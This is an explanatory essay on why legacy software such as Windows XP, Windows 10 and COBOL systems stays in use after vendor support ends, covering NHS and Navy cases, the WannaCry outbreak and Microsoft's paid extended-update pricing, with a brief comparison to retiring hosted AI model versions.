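# Legacy software too embedded to retire, from Windows XP to COBOL systems, and what it implies for dominant AI models

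## How software is retired and why users keep it

A legacy system is an old computer system that stays in use because an organisation's work depends on it. The Rotherham NHS Foundation Trust, which runs hospital services in the north of England, has several. By October 2025 the trust had moved about 98% of its Windows computers to Windows 11. The other 2% could not be upgraded because the software supplied with some medical equipment did not work on Windows 11. Microsoft had stopped issuing free security fixes for the previous version, Windows 10, two weeks earlier. According to Digital Health News' *Medical device suppliers stalling NHS upgrade to Windows 11* (2025), one supplier quoted £25,000 to make a three-year-old device compatible. The trust kept its old devices running in a quarantined part of its network and continued negotiating. Its director of health informatics, James Rawlinson,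 compared this to driving without insurance. If something went wrong, the trust would have to disconnect the devices, and a cardiology system might then be unable to read patients' pacemakers.

Banks have similar trouble with cash machines. Steve Hensley of KAL, a company that sells cash-machine software, told ATM Marketplace that most banks had planned or started moving to Windows 11 but some had yet to act, and that even many recently bought machines could not run the new system. KAL sells a workaround, so Hensley has a commercial interest in emphasizing the problem, but hardware was also an obstacle at Rotherham, where between 30% and 40% of the roughly 7,000 devices the trust upgraded over three years needed new hardware.

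The UK government's *Updated Definition of Legacy IT*, dated August 2026, classes a system as legacy when its continued use creates a persistent and unacceptable burden or risk, whatever its age. A system can qualify because it is past its support date, because too few people know how to maintain it, or because it relies on another legacy system, so even a newer system can be legacy. Computer Weekly reported that a parliamentary committee, using an earlier definition, estimated that 28% of central government systems were legacy in 2024. These problems give owners good reasons to retire a system, but they don't explain why it is still in use.

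### From release to end of support

Vendors usually retire commercial software on a timetable. Microsoft publishes the end date for many of its products on the day of launch. Microsoft's *Overview* of its policies describes a typical course of five years in which the company repairs faults of all kinds and considers requests for new features, followed by five years in which it supplies security fixes. At the end of support, a vendor stops issuing free fixes, but installed copies keep running. Windows 10 computers, for example, still worked after support ended on 14 October 2025.

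Once a vendor ends support for a program, its users normally stop receiving patches, which are small updates that repair flaws. The flaws that matter most let an outsider take control of a machine or read its data. Souppaya and Scarfone (2022) point out in *Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning*, written for the US standards agency NIST, that only a patch or a newer version removes such a flaw completely while leaving the program's functions intact. An organisation can put a firewall in front of the vulnerable machine, or isolate it as Rotherham did, but the flaw remains.

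The danger also grows with time, for a reason Microsoft (2013) described before support for Windows XP ended in April 2014. Successive versions of an operating system share a good deal of code. When the vendor patches the new version, attackers can compare the code before and after to find the flaw that was repaired, then check whether the old version has it too. If it does, they have a working method of attack against a flaw that nobody will fix. Each month's patches for the new version can therefore reveal more ways to attack the old one. Microsoft wanted its customers to upgrade, so it had an interest in making this sound alarming, but it also reported that 45 of its security bulletins between July 2012 and July 2013 covered flaws that affected Windows XP.

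Fortune (2020) reported that the security company Palo Alto Networks classed 83% of internet-connected medical imaging devices as vulnerable that year, up from 56% two years before. One of the company's engineers attributed the rise to the end of support for Windows 7. Palo Alto Networks sells protection against such attacks, and its figures count vulnerable devices, not hacked ones. Still, so large a rise shows how one vendor, by ending support, can make equipment that other companies built and hospitals own less secure. IATA's *Windows 10* (2026), a notice from the airlines' trade association, warns of another problem, that other companies' programs and drivers (the small programs that operate a printer or a scanner) may work only partly on an unsupported system, or not at all.

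When a product reaches its end-of-support date, the vendor usually stops fixing it. The vendor can also keep fixing it for some customers, an arrangement known as extended support. Microsoft, however, uses "Extended Support" for the second five years of a product's ordinary life, before the end of support. It calls the later arrangement Extended Security Updates, which Microsoft (2020) describes as a "last resort option", available for certain products for at most three years. Occasionally a vendor gives a fix to everybody, as Microsoft did for Windows XP during the WannaCry attack of 2017.

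A vendor can also stop a product from running with a kill switch, which is code or a control that lets the vendor disable the product after people have installed it. Few vendors have used one on a widely used program, though Adobe did by building a shutdown date into Flash Player. Vendors more often remove a part. In October 2025, attackers were exploiting a flaw in a modem driver that had come with Windows for two decades, and Microsoft responded by deleting the driver from Windows (Krebs on Security, 2025). That month's update removed the driver even from computers that still had such a modem, while the driver and its flaw remained on any computer whose user refused the update.

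An organisation other than the vendor may also force users to stop using old software. Northern Ireland's health service let Windows 10 machines connect to its network for a year after Microsoft's support ended. Its Business Services Organisation then told contractors, in *Windows 10 End of Life HSCNI Network Connectivity* (2026), that it would block every connection attempt from these machines from 14 October 2026. Contractors could keep using their old computers, but not to connect to the network they needed for their work. For a machine used only to connect to that network, the block is close to a shutdown.

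### Where the program runs

Which of these courses a vendor can take depends largely on where the program runs. Installed software sits on the user's own machine, so the vendor cannot withdraw it without a built-in kill switch or updates that the user still accepts. Otherwise, the vendor can only stop maintaining and supporting the program. The user can then keep running it, at their own risk, for as long as the hardware lasts.

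Hosted software runs on the vendor's servers and users reach it over a network, so they cannot keep using it after the vendor shuts it down. Microsoft distinguishes the end of support for a product from the retirement of a service, which makes the service unavailable. The company promises at least 12 months' notice before it retires a service of this kind. Hosting benefits customers because the vendor does the patching, and Souppaya and Scarfone list moving to hosted software as one way an organisation can transfer part of its risk. But the organisation also gives up some control, because it cannot keep an older version that suited it better.

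Most commercial AI models run on the provider's computers. A company that builds a customer-service program on such a model never receives the model itself. Its program sends each question to the provider through an API, the interface other companies' programs use to call the model, and receives an answer. A model version is one fixed set of trained weights, the numbers that determine the answers, sold under its own name or date. To retire a version, the provider stops accepting requests for it. Programs that request it by name then get an error message, unless the provider redirects the requests to a different model. Open-weight models are the exception because anyone can download and run them. They behave like installed software, and their developer cannot take them back.

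Technically, a vendor can withdraw a hosted product fairly simply, while withdrawing an installed one is nearly impossible. But users of installed software can keep running it after support ends, whereas a vendor that shuts off a hosted product leaves them no such option and gets the blame. Rotherham could respond to the end of support by doing little, at some risk, and Microsoft did not have to care whether the trust was ready. If the medical devices had been due to stop working on 14 October, the trust and every hospital like it would have had strong reason to press for a delay beforehand.

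### Why users stay

Surprise rarely explains why users keep retired software. Windows XP's end date followed a published timetable, and Microsoft gave users about 1,000 days' warning. Even so, the cash-machine industry's association expected only 38% of machines to have moved to a newer system by the deadline, according to Communications of the ACM. Either operators needed more time or they had too little incentive to switch.

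Users generally keep old software because of switching cost, which is the money, time and risk involved in moving to a replacement. The price of the new software is often a small part of it. The US Social Security Administration pays pensions with the help of programs in COBOL, a programming language from the late 1950s. Insurance Journal's *The Race to Fix Aging Computer Systems Heats Up With AI’s Help* (2025) cites an unnamed person who said the agency expected overhauling that code to take three years and cost about $1 billion, even with AI doing some of the work. A single anonymous estimate of a project still being planned is weak evidence for the exact sum, but its rough size shows why an agency might keep postponing the work.

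Some users can afford to upgrade but cannot do so without the supplier. Regulators check medical equipment together with its software, and the supplier may have completed those checks for only one version of Windows. A hospital that upgrades Windows on its own risks having a device that no longer works or is not approved to run on the new version. At Rotherham, suppliers cited checks by the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency as a reason for not supporting Windows 11. Rawlinson accepted that the checks should be strict but objected to the cost, since a hospital might spend £34,000 on equipment and have to spend it all again three years later. The supplier decides when to repeat the checks and also sells the replacement, so it has little reason to hurry.

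The old code itself creates other obstacles, starting with the shortage of people who can read it. In 2025 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, identified the 11 federal systems most in need of replacement or overhaul. Two belong to the Treasury and are 59 and 51 years old. Both run on COBOL and assembly language, a notation close to the machine's own instructions, and GAO's *Agencies Need to Plan for Modernizing Critical Decades-Old Legacy Systems* (2025) notes that fewer and fewer people have the skills to support them. Agencies may have to pay a premium for such staff, which can delay replacement by using up money that could have gone towards a new system. The shortage can also delay replacement because the few people who understand the old system would have to explain it to the builders of the new one. By February 2025, agencies had finished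 modernising three of the ten critical systems that GAO had singled out in 2019.

Those builders need the explanation because old code is full of rules that nobody wrote down anywhere else. A programmer meets an odd case and adds a few lines to handle it, and thirty years later those lines are the only record that the case exists. PC Gamer retells an example from the programmer Joel Spolsky. The game SimCity had a bug that made it read memory it had already given back to the operating system. This did no harm on the previous version of Windows, which left the contents in place, but the game failed on test versions of Windows 95. Microsoft traced the fault and added code that checked whether SimCity was running and, if so, managed memory differently. Someone writing a memory manager from a general specification would not think to include a rule about SimCity, and the game would fail without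 it. In a benefits or payroll system, the forgotten rule may decide what somebody gets paid.

SimCity's bug is an example of what programmers call Hyrum's law, after the Google engineer Hyrum Wright. Under this law, once a system has enough users, each of its observable behaviours will have somebody depending on it, whatever the vendor promises in the documentation. The behaviour may be a side effect or a mistake, and the people who depend on it usually don't know it. As use grows, the vendor has less freedom to change the system, because any change will break something for someone.

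Old software can depend on accidental details of the operating system, as a seaplane in the 2004 game *Grand Theft Auto: San Andreas* shows. PC Gamer's *A Windows 11 update revealed a 2-decade old bug* describes how a programmer known as Silent investigated after players installed a 2024 update to Windows 11 and found that the plane had vanished. The game's data file lacked the plane's wheel sizes, probably because an earlier game in the series had classed it as a boat. The game instead used whatever values were left in temporary memory. For twenty years those came from the vehicle loaded just before, and they worked well enough. Under Windows 10, a system routine was already overwriting memory four bytes away. The Windows 11 update changed how that routine used memory, so it overwrote the leftover values too, and the game placed the plane more than a quadrillion light years up in the sky.

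Microsoft had rescued SimCity, and some players thought it owed them the same. The Windows routine at issue is part of a mechanism that stops two parts of a program from interfering with each other. *Why is Windows still tinkering with critical sections?* (Chen, 2025) explains that Microsoft keeps changing the mechanism because programs use it so heavily that small inefficiencies add up. One reader replied that old programs should keep the old behaviour unless their developers opted in to the new. Chen, a Microsoft engineer, answered that no code could ever change if leftover memory counted as a promise. The game's maker had also fixed the fault in later releases, and Chen asked how many old, unpatched versions of a program Microsoft was supposed to test. This is a fair engineering answer, but it does not explain why people still ran the old version, which depended on an accident inside Windows.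 Another reader explained that a popular add-on for playing with others over the internet worked only with that version.

Microsoft made the change anyway and left a volunteer to repair the seaplane. It is harder for a company to do this when the change would disrupt a pension payment or a pacemaker clinic. Dependence on a product plainly costs users money and makes them less safe, but it can also constrain the vendor. A company that is technically able to end a product may still have to postpone the date, resume the fixes or bring the product back. The cases of Windows, Flash, COBOL and the AI models help show when dependence takes away a vendor's power to withdraw a product.

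## Windows XP: security patches after the end of support

Microsoft ended support for Windows XP on 8 April 2014, more than twelve years after releasing it. According to Computer Weekly's *Government signs £5.5m Microsoft deal to extend Windows XP support*, XP still ran on an estimated 27% of the world's desktop computers. In September 2013, it ran on 85% of the roughly 800,000 PCs in Britain's National Health Service. Microsoft had told users to expect no more free patches, but it issued one 23 days after support ended and more in May 2017, June 2017 and May 2019.

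### The first exception

On 26 April 2014 Microsoft warned that attackers were already using a flaw in its web browser, Internet Explorer. The flaw affected versions 6 to 11, including those on XP. Microsoft released a fix on 1 May, outside its usual monthly schedule. In *Security update released to address recent Internet Explorer vulnerability*, Childs (2014) announced that XP users would get the fix too, but reminded them that XP was unsupported and that they should move to Windows 7 or 8.1.

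Microsoft made the exception because of the flaw's "proximity to the end of support", according to The Next Web's *Microsoft patches IE zero-day flaw, issues special security update for Windows XP* (2014). Microsoft also said that it had seen very few attacks and that the concerns were "frankly, overblown". This is an odd defence of an emergency patch, because if the danger was small, the date was the only reason left, and Microsoft did not say how close to that date a flaw had to be. Bad publicity may also have mattered, since Microsoft's *Updating Internet Explorer and Driving Security* (2014) acknowledges that several days of news coverage had been "tough for our customers and for us". The Next Web thought the exception was a mistake because a free fix gave people a reason to stay on XP.

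### Paying for patches

Microsoft sold large customers extended support for XP, which it called custom support. The UK government bought a year of it for £5.548 million, covering central and local government, schools and the NHS until April 2015. The contract also covered Office 2003 and Exchange 2003. Any public body that wanted the patches had to have a "robust plan" to leave XP within the year.

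Sarah Hurrell of the Crown Commercial Service, which negotiated the contract, told Computer Weekly that buying centrally had saved at least £20 million. Hurrell saw no sense in each organisation paying separately for the same fixes. The size of the saving suggests that the price had little to do with Microsoft's costs, since supplying an existing patch to another customer costs almost nothing.

In June 2015 the US Navy paid $9.1 million for a second year of custom support for 100,000 workstations. Defense One's *Navy forks over $9.1 million for XP support* (2015) puts the cost at $91 per machine. Some of these machines belonged to command and control systems on the government's classified network. According to a Navy document quoted in CIO New Zealand's *US Navy Warfare Systems Command just paid millions*, without the contract the Navy would have no patches for newly discovered flaws in these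 systems.

Bekker (2015), in *Hard Data on Windows XP Support Costs from the Navy*, explains that the Navy was late because ships at sea could not take their networks down for long periods of maintenance and delays to another contract had held up the work ashore. Hackett (2015), in *Why the U.S. Navy is still paying Microsoft millions for Windows XP*, quotes a spokesman who gave a more familiar reason, that the Navy used older applications that depended on older versions of Windows. A third year of support would have roughly doubled the Navy's annual bill and brought the total to $30.8 million. The US Army was paying for support on more than 8,000 devices, and the tax authorities were paying too.

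Other reports give much higher prices. According to Millennium Post's *Microsoft's free custom support could have stopped 'WannaCrypt'*, the Financial Times reported that custom support cost $200 per device in 2014, $400 the next year and $1,000 after that. The Register's *While Microsoft griped about NSA exploit stockpiles, it stockpiled patches* (2017) gives the NHS's prices as $200, $400 and $800. These figures do not fit the bulk contracts. If the NHS still had about 680,000 XP machines in April 2014, the UK government paid around £8 for each, or less once the rest of the public sector is counted. The Navy paid less than a quarter of the second-year price. The higher figures were probably list prices that large buyers negotiated down, though smaller organisations may have had to pay them.

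In all the accounts, the price of custom support climbed steeply. A Microsoft spokesperson called this support a "stopgap measure" and said the company would rather its customers upgraded, according to *Microsoft withheld update that could have slowed WannaCry* (2017), a report in Inquirer Technology. Rising prices push customers to upgrade but also bring in more money from those who cannot, so they are poor evidence of which effect Microsoft wanted.

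The UK government stopped paying for Windows XP support after a year. The Crown Commercial Service had negotiated a new contract, but Computer Weekly's *Whitehall technology chiefs vetoed new Windows XP support deal* (2015) reports that the departments' technology chiefs blocked it to force the last users off XP. Departments could still buy support on their own. According to IT Pro's *Gov ends £5.5m XP custom support contract* (2015), the NHS and London's Metropolitan Police were still using XP, but the government defended the decision by saying departments had had seven years' warning. The Register later blamed the health secretary, Jeremy Hunt, and a wish to save money. Computer Weekly's account dates from the time of the decision and fits the government's explanation better.

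About £2 million of the proposed contract was for XP. Computer Weekly inferred that as much as a third of the government's XP machines had yet to migrate. If the price per machine had doubled in the meantime, the share would have been closer to a fifth.

### How the worm spread

The next free patch for XP came after a much more serious attack. The US National Security Agency had an exploit called EternalBlue, code that takes advantage of a flaw in the part of Windows that shares files between computers. Somebody stole it, and *Microsoft's Old Software Is Dangerous. Is There a Duty to Fix It?* (Roberts, 2017) reports that the agency warned Microsoft. On 14 March 2017 Microsoft repaired the flaw in the versions of Windows it still supported. A month later a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue on the internet, where any criminal could get it.

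WannaCry appeared on 12 May, 59 days after the patch. It was ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files and demands payment for the key. It was also a worm, so it copied itself from computer to computer without anyone opening an attachment or clicking a link.

Windows computers share files through a protocol called SMB. A computer with SMB switched on accepts requests from other machines, such as to open a document in a shared folder. An infected computer sent SMB requests to the other machines on its network and, as Sophos describes, to random internet addresses.

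When a vulnerable machine replied, the worm sent it data designed to trigger the flaw. The Windows code handled a size as a 32-bit number in one place and as a 16-bit number, which cannot exceed 65,535, in another, so Windows put more data into a block of memory than it could hold. The excess spilled into neighbouring memory, and an attacker who arranged it carefully could make the computer run instructions of their choice.

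These instructions installed a second stolen tool, a backdoor called DoublePulsar, through which the worm delivered and started a copy of itself. The method sometimes failed, and Kryptos Logic's *WannaCry* (2017) found that the worm tried each address up to five times. The worm also looked for machines where somebody had already installed DoublePulsar, which let it skip the first step. Each new copy encrypted the files on its machine and began searching for other machines to infect.

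First, however, each new copy tried to contact an unregistered web address and stopped if it got an answer. Kryptos Logic, a security company, presumes that this was a botched attempt to avoid analysis. Researchers study malware on isolated machines, some of which answer every web request, so a reply from an unregistered address would have suggested that the worm was being studied. On 12 May a Kryptos Logic researcher known as MalwareTech found the address in the worm's code and registered it as part of his normal work, without at first knowing that it was a kill switch. New copies of the worm then received an answer and did no damage.

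One unpatched machine can endanger a whole organisation because it gives the worm a way past the firewall. An organisation can fairly easily block SMB requests from the internet, but it usually has to allow them internally so that staff can use shared folders. Once the worm has infected one computer inside the network, it can reach every other unpatched one. Kryptos Logic describes an organisation that escaped for the first few days, then had a single infection on 18 May. By 25 May its network had contacted the kill-switch address nearly 150,000 times, which Kryptos Logic took to mean at least 15,000 infected machines. Without the kill switch, all of them could have lost their files.

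Patching protected machines from this route of attack, but their owners could still be affected by infections elsewhere. A hospital with fully patched computers, for example, could lose access to test results on a neighbour's infected ones.

### The patch of 12 May 2017

Late that Friday, Microsoft released the patch for Windows XP, Windows 8 and Windows Server 2003 to everyone. Microsoft's *Customer Guidance for WannaCrypt attacks* called this a "highly unusual step" and justified it by the potential impact on customers and the principle of "protecting our customer ecosystem overall". The second reason, which differs from the one Microsoft gave in 2014, treats an unprotected XP machine as a danger to other people's computers as well as its owner's. Morris (2017), in *Microsoft Windows Now Patched Against WannaCry Ransomware Attack*, draws a comparison with a biological virus, which spreads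 through people who have no protection.

Microsoft had finished the XP patch three months earlier. The Register examined the files and found that Microsoft had built and digitally signed them on 11 and 13 February, in the same week as the patches for supported versions. The Register concluded that customers with custom support had probably received the patch long before the outbreak. Asked about the timing, Microsoft only referred The Register to an earlier blog post.

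Microsoft's public statements strongly suggest that paying customers had the XP patch before the public did. Its guidance on 12 May described XP as "in custom support only" and said it was making the security update for such systems "broadly available". CIO Africa's *Microsoft delivers fixes for XP, Windows 8 and Windows Server 2003* explains that Microsoft already had the patches because of the custom support programme. These sources don't establish exactly when paying customers got the XP patch, but the programme existed to sell them patches, and Microsoft had no obvious reason to withhold this one.

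Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, blamed the attack on governments that stockpile flaws instead of reporting them, and The Register replied that Microsoft had been stockpiling the fix. Roberts pointed out that a car maker can face enormous liability if it fails to warn drivers of a defect, while a software company may even gain from leaving old flaws unfixed, since they encourage people to buy the new version. Jennifer Granick, a law professor at Stanford, told Roberts that it would be unreasonable to hold Microsoft liable for anything people could do with the 50 million lines of code in Windows 10. Jeremiah Grossman of the security company SentinelOne thought Microsoft had done all anyone could reasonably expect, but suggested that governments might require vendors to publish the source code of retired products used in critical places so that others could repair them.

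Granick's point is a good one about software in general, but it does not settle the XP case. Microsoft had already found and repaired this flaw, and nobody was asking it to find every other flaw in a sixteen-year-old program. The remaining question was whether to give away a patch that other customers had paid for. But those customers are probably the reason the patch existed. Had Microsoft stopped all work on XP in 2014, it would have had to start writing and testing a fix while the worm was spreading.

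### The harm to the English health service

WannaCry affected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries. The NHS was its best-known victim in Britain, and many people blamed XP. Krebs on Security (2017) reported that many of the worst-hit organisations were running unsupported versions of Windows, and repeated British press reports that about 90% of NHS care facilities still used XP.

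The National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017) gives the fullest account of the damage. The office, which audits public spending for Parliament, found that the attack had affected at least 80 of the 236 NHS trusts in England. The worm locked staff out of devices at 34 of them. The other 46 were not recorded as infected but reported disruption. Some had shut down their email and other systems as a precaution because they had received no timely instructions from central authorities, and some shared records with an infected trust. The worm also infected 603 other NHS organisations, nearly all of them GP practices.

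NHS England counted 6,912 cancelled appointments and estimated the total at 19,494 by adding the usual number of follow-up visits. At least 139 patients with an urgent referral for possible cancer had their appointments cancelled. Five hospitals sent some emergency patients elsewhere. Trusts reported no harm to patients, and the health department said no NHS organisation paid the ransom. The NHS had not calculated the total cost of the disruption when the auditors reported.

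Most of the infected NHS devices ran Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported. Their owners could have installed the free patch in March, and NHS Digital, which was responsible for the health service's national IT systems, sent alerts on 17 March and 28 April telling them to do so. But NHS Digital could not compel trusts to act, and the health department had no formal way to check whether they had complied. Even without the patch, trusts could have kept the worm out by managing their internet firewalls properly. NHS Digital had inspected 88 trusts before the attack, and all had failed.

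On the day of the attack, about 5% of the NHS's computers and medical equipment ran XP, while more than 90% of devices ran Windows 7. The 90% figure for XP reported in the press was probably the share of organisations with at least one XP machine, which is a poor measure of how much the NHS depended on XP. The defence secretary, Michael Fallon, mistakenly claimed that fewer than 5% of trusts used XP, apparently confusing trusts with devices.

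The NHS had moved most of its computers off XP. The proportion fell from 85% of PCs in 2013 to about 35% of users in early 2015, according to Defense One, and then to 5%. These measures differ slightly, but the decline is clear. By 2017 the larger problem was that trusts had moved to a supported system but failed to patch it.

Some of the remaining XP devices were MRI scanners and other equipment with XP built in, which only the supplier could update. NHS England and NHS Digital told the auditors that suppliers' support was often poor. Trusts could disconnect these machines from the network, but staff then had to find another way to transfer the scans. By 19 May NHS England had identified 1,220 infected pieces of diagnostic equipment, about 1% of the total. That count excludes equipment that trusts disconnected to protect it.

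### Which machines carried the worm

Outside the NHS, WannaCry also appears to have hit mainly Windows 7. Ten days after the outbreak, Costin Raiu, research director at the security company Kaspersky Lab, said that 98.4% of the WannaCry attacks the company's software had detected were on Windows 7. He had seen fewer than a dozen cases on XP and thought most of them came from researchers infecting their own machines, according to Computerworld's *No, Windows XP didn't fuel WannaCry*.

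Dark Reading's *WannaCry Hit Windows 7 Machines Most* describes these figures as infections, but Kaspersky was counting attacks that its software had blocked. The figures cover only computers with that software installed, and those computers may not have been typical. Another security company, BitSight, put Windows 7's share of infections at only 67%.

Even so, an unusual set of customers can hardly explain why Kaspersky saw almost no attacks on XP. About 8% of Windows computers ran XP at the time, and 53% ran Windows 7. If the worm had spread equally well on both, Kaspersky should have seen one attack on XP for every six or seven on Windows 7. Its customers would have had to avoid XP almost entirely for it to see only a dozen attacks on XP.

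Kryptos Logic's laboratory tests provide a better explanation. The company ran WannaCry on one machine and connected it to others that lacked the patch. The worm infected a Windows 7 computer after several attempts. It infected neither of two XP computers, although the one with the later updates crashed at random. To make infection easier, Kryptos Logic then installed the DoublePulsar backdoor on the machines by hand. The Windows 7 computer was infected again and began to spread the worm, while both XP computers kept crashing and restarting.

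When the researchers started WannaCry directly on an XP machine, it encrypted the files as usual. XP also had the flaw that EternalBlue exploited. But WannaCry's version of the exploit could not reliably load the worm onto XP over a network, so the worm usually did not spread through XP machines. A handful of test machines would be weak evidence alone, but the results agree with Raiu's reading of the worm's code, which in his view supported only Windows 7 and Windows Server 2008, and with Microsoft's own analysis, a copy of which appears on Vulners.

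The popular account is therefore wrong about how WannaCry spread. It may be more accurate about the disruption, because crashes also stop hospitals from using their computers. Kryptos Logic thought the worm had probably caused many crashes that nobody traced to it, and counts of infections would not include them.

### What the emergency patch could do

The XP patch cannot have done much to stop the outbreak of 12 May. The worm was barely spreading through XP, and MalwareTech activated the kill switch that evening. The patch also reached XP machines slowly, because owners had to find and download it themselves. Several readers of Krebs on Security tried to install it and got an error message that the patch was for a different version of Windows. An MRI scanner that only its supplier could update might not have received the patch for months, if ever.

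An earlier release would probably not have changed much either. The Financial Times argued that a free XP patch in March could have slowed the attack. But Windows 7 owners had a free patch that month, and many had not installed it two months later. There is little reason to think XP owners would have been more careful, and their machines hardly spread the worm anyway. If the UK government had kept paying for custom support after 2015, the NHS could have protected its few remaining XP machines, but the unpatched Windows 7 computers would have been just as vulnerable. The effect on Windows Server 2003 is less certain because Kryptos Logic did not test that system.

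The patch was more useful against later attacks. The kill switch worked only while its web address responded, and attackers repeatedly flooded the address with traffic to knock it offline. Some internet providers and firewall operators may have blocked the address because they thought it was malicious, which would have removed the protection from their own users. Altered copies of the worm with different addresses appeared about a day into the outbreak, and anyone with modest skill could have deleted the check. Kryptos Logic estimated that the kill switch prevented between 14 and 16 million infections and reinfections within two weeks, which gives some idea of how many vulnerable machines were still connected.

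Raiu believed Microsoft was worried that somebody would adapt the exploit to work properly on XP. If so, the patch was a sensible precaution. It closed the flaw whether or not the kill switch kept working, and should also have stopped WannaCry from crashing the machine. Its value is very hard to measure because it lay in preventing attacks that had not happened yet.

### More patches, and the same policy

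A month later Microsoft patched XP again without waiting for an outbreak. Microsoft (2017) said on 13 June that some newly reviewed flaws carried an elevated risk of attack by governments or copycat groups. Digital Guardian's *A Patch Tuesday Present From Microsoft* reported fixes for nearly 20 flaws in older versions of Windows, some dating back to 2009. One was another flaw in SMB, and Bitdefender reported that attackers were already exploiting it on newer versions of Windows.

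This time Microsoft said where the patches came from. Its *June 2017 security update release* (2017) says that some were new and that others already existed for older systems under custom support agreements. Microsoft was again giving away patches it had been selling. Its accompanying instructions (2017) add that the update did not check whether a copy of Windows was genuine, so people with pirated copies could install it too. That makes commercial sense only if Microsoft was trying to protect everyone else from those machines, because a worm spreads just as well from a pirated copy.

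The same instructions state that the release "should not be interpreted as a change in policy". Eric Doerr of Microsoft's security team repeated the point and added that even a fully patched old system lacked the defences of a new one. Microsoft was formally right, since it had promised XP users nothing and in an ordinary month still gave them nothing. But it had now issued free patches on three occasions since the end of support, and users could reasonably expect it to do so again if the danger was great enough.

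Microsoft released another public patch for XP on 14 May 2019, more than five years after support ended. It fixed BlueKeep, a flaw in Remote Desktop Services, which lets a person operate a Windows computer from another machine. An attacker needed neither a password nor any action by the user, so a worm could have spread through the flaw much as WannaCry had spread through SMB. The flaw affected XP and Windows 7 but not Windows 8 or 10. Microsoft had not yet seen anyone use it in an attack, and it released the XP and Windows 7 patches on the same day. In 2017, XP users without a support contract had waited 59 days longer than Windows 7 users for the patch to the SMB flaw.

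## Windows 10: selling extra years of updates

*When to use Windows 10 Extended Security Updates* (Leznek, 2024) listed the business prices for extended support eighteen months before Microsoft stopped free fixes on 14 October 2025. Large customers had negotiated contracts for XP's custom support, but any business could buy extended support for Windows 10 from a price list, even for a single computer. Microsoft also offered extended support to home users for the first time.

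### The terms

Microsoft charges businesses $61 per computer for the first year of extra updates and doubles the price each year, to $122 and then $244. It sells at most three years, the last ending on 10 October 2028. Customers get the security fixes that Microsoft rates critical or important, but no new features or general technical support. Businesses that manage their updates through Microsoft's cloud tools pay $45 in the first year, and virtual machines in Microsoft's cloud get the fixes free. Schools pay $1 per computer for the first year, according to Directions on Microsoft (2025).

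Leznek described $61 as similar to the first-year price for Windows 7. ITPro's *New Windows 10 prices show Microsoft is getting desperate* puts that price at $25, rising to $50 and then $100. Microsoft charged more for some editions of Windows 7 than for others, which probably explains the difference.

The consumer offer, announced in October 2024, was one year of updates for $30. In June 2025, Microsoft added two ways to avoid the fee, described in *Stay secure with Windows 11, Copilot+ PCs and Windows 365*. Users could sync their settings to Microsoft's cloud or spend 1,000 points from Microsoft Rewards, its loyalty scheme. Under the terms in *Windows 10 Consumer Extended Security Updates (ESU)*, one licence covers up to ten computers, but every user needs a Microsoft account, even those who pay. The offer excludes computers managed by an organisation, so a company can't use it to avoid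 the business price.

The Dutch Consumers' Association called for longer support in July 2025, according to TechCentral.ie's *Dutch consumer body forces Microsoft into about turn on upgrades* (2025). Euroconsumers, a group of five national consumer organisations, wrote to Microsoft on 29 July. Its letter relied mainly on Article 6(6) of the EU's Digital Markets Act, which bars the largest platform companies from restricting users' ability to switch between services. Help Net Security's *European Windows 10 users get an additional year of free security updates* reports that Euroconsumers thought paid or conditional access to the updates would break this rule. People who must use Microsoft's cloud to get a security fix have less reason to try a competitor's.

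Microsoft conceded within eight weeks, and Euroconsumers' *Response to Microsoft’s Letter* (2025), dated 22 September, records the group welcoming a free year of updates in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) without requiring backups or Rewards points. Users there still had to sign in with a Microsoft account, and Thurrott's *Microsoft Accepts to Make Windows 10 Extended Security Updates Free* quotes Microsoft's warning that the updates would stop if they went up to 60 days without signing in.

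### What the doubling price does

Suppose an office has 1,000 Windows 10 computers and pays the standard business price.

| Year ending | Fee per computer | Fee for 1,000 computers | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2026 | $61 | $61,000 | $61,000 |
| October 2027 | $122 | $122,000 | $183,000 |
| October 2028 | $244 | $244,000 | $427,000 |

Replacing all the machines would cost about twice the three-year total. Windows Central's *Windows 10 support has ended* recommends a laptop that sold for about $879, so 1,000 of them would cost $879,000, before any bulk discount or setup costs. But paying the fees would only delay this expense, because the office will have to replace its computers eventually.

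If a new laptop lasts five years, an office puts off about $176 in costs for each year it keeps an old machine. Updates cost $61 per machine in the first year, which leaves the office $115 ahead. Because the price doubles each year, it is only $54 ahead in the second year and loses $68 in the third. If new laptops lasted seven years instead, the office would only about break even in the second year.

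*Een jaar na einde support Windows 10* (2026), a Dutch article for companies that manage other firms' computers, is much less favourable to waiting. It puts the extra cost of a two-year delay at more than €14,000 for 25 machines, on top of the unavoidable cost of replacing them. Its readers sell migration work, and its estimate leaves out the value of using the old machines for longer. But the article also points out that a memory shortage raised the average price of a PC by more than 18% in 2026. At that rate, the $879 laptop would cost about $1,037. An office that waited a year would have lost more to the price rise than to Microsoft's fee, turning the first year's saving into a loss.

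If a computer can already run Windows 11, the upgrade is free, so the office pays $61 per machine only to postpone the testing and installation. Microsoft also discourages businesses from saving money by waiting to enroll until a serious flaw appears. A business that joins in the second year must pay for the first year too, a total of $183 per computer according to Windows Forum's *Windows 10 ESU Year 2* (2026).

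Computer Weekly describes the pricing as a way to encourage migration to Windows 11 or to virtual machines in Microsoft's cloud. The published three-year limit and yearly price increases also let a business budget for its migration.

### How many computers stayed on Windows 10

The most widely quoted figures come from StatCounter, which records the operating systems of visitors to a sample of websites. At the end of October 2025, Windows 10 ran on 41.71% of Windows computers and Windows 11 on just over 55%, according to Novyny.live's *Windows 10 is falling behind*. In November, the first full month after the deadline, Windows 10's share rose slightly to 42.7%. By November 2026, nearly 28% of the world's desktop web traffic still came from Windows 10, according to *Een jaar na einde support Windows 10*. XP had about the same share of desktops when its support ended.

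These figures are rough. TechRadar's *Windows 11 still can't topple its older sibling* warns that StatCounter samples a limited number of websites. StatCounter also gives more weight to computers that browse a lot and misses machines that never open a web page, such as a hospital scanner or cash machine. Windows Report's *Windows 11 Market Share Explodes to 72.78% in February 2026* reported that Windows 10's share fell 9.5 percentage points in one month, to 26.27%. Microsoft counts more than 1.4 billion active Windows devices, so a real change of that size would mean over 130 million computers left Windows 10 in 28 days. It is more likely that the sample changed, which makes the monthly movements unreliable, though the long-term decline is believable.

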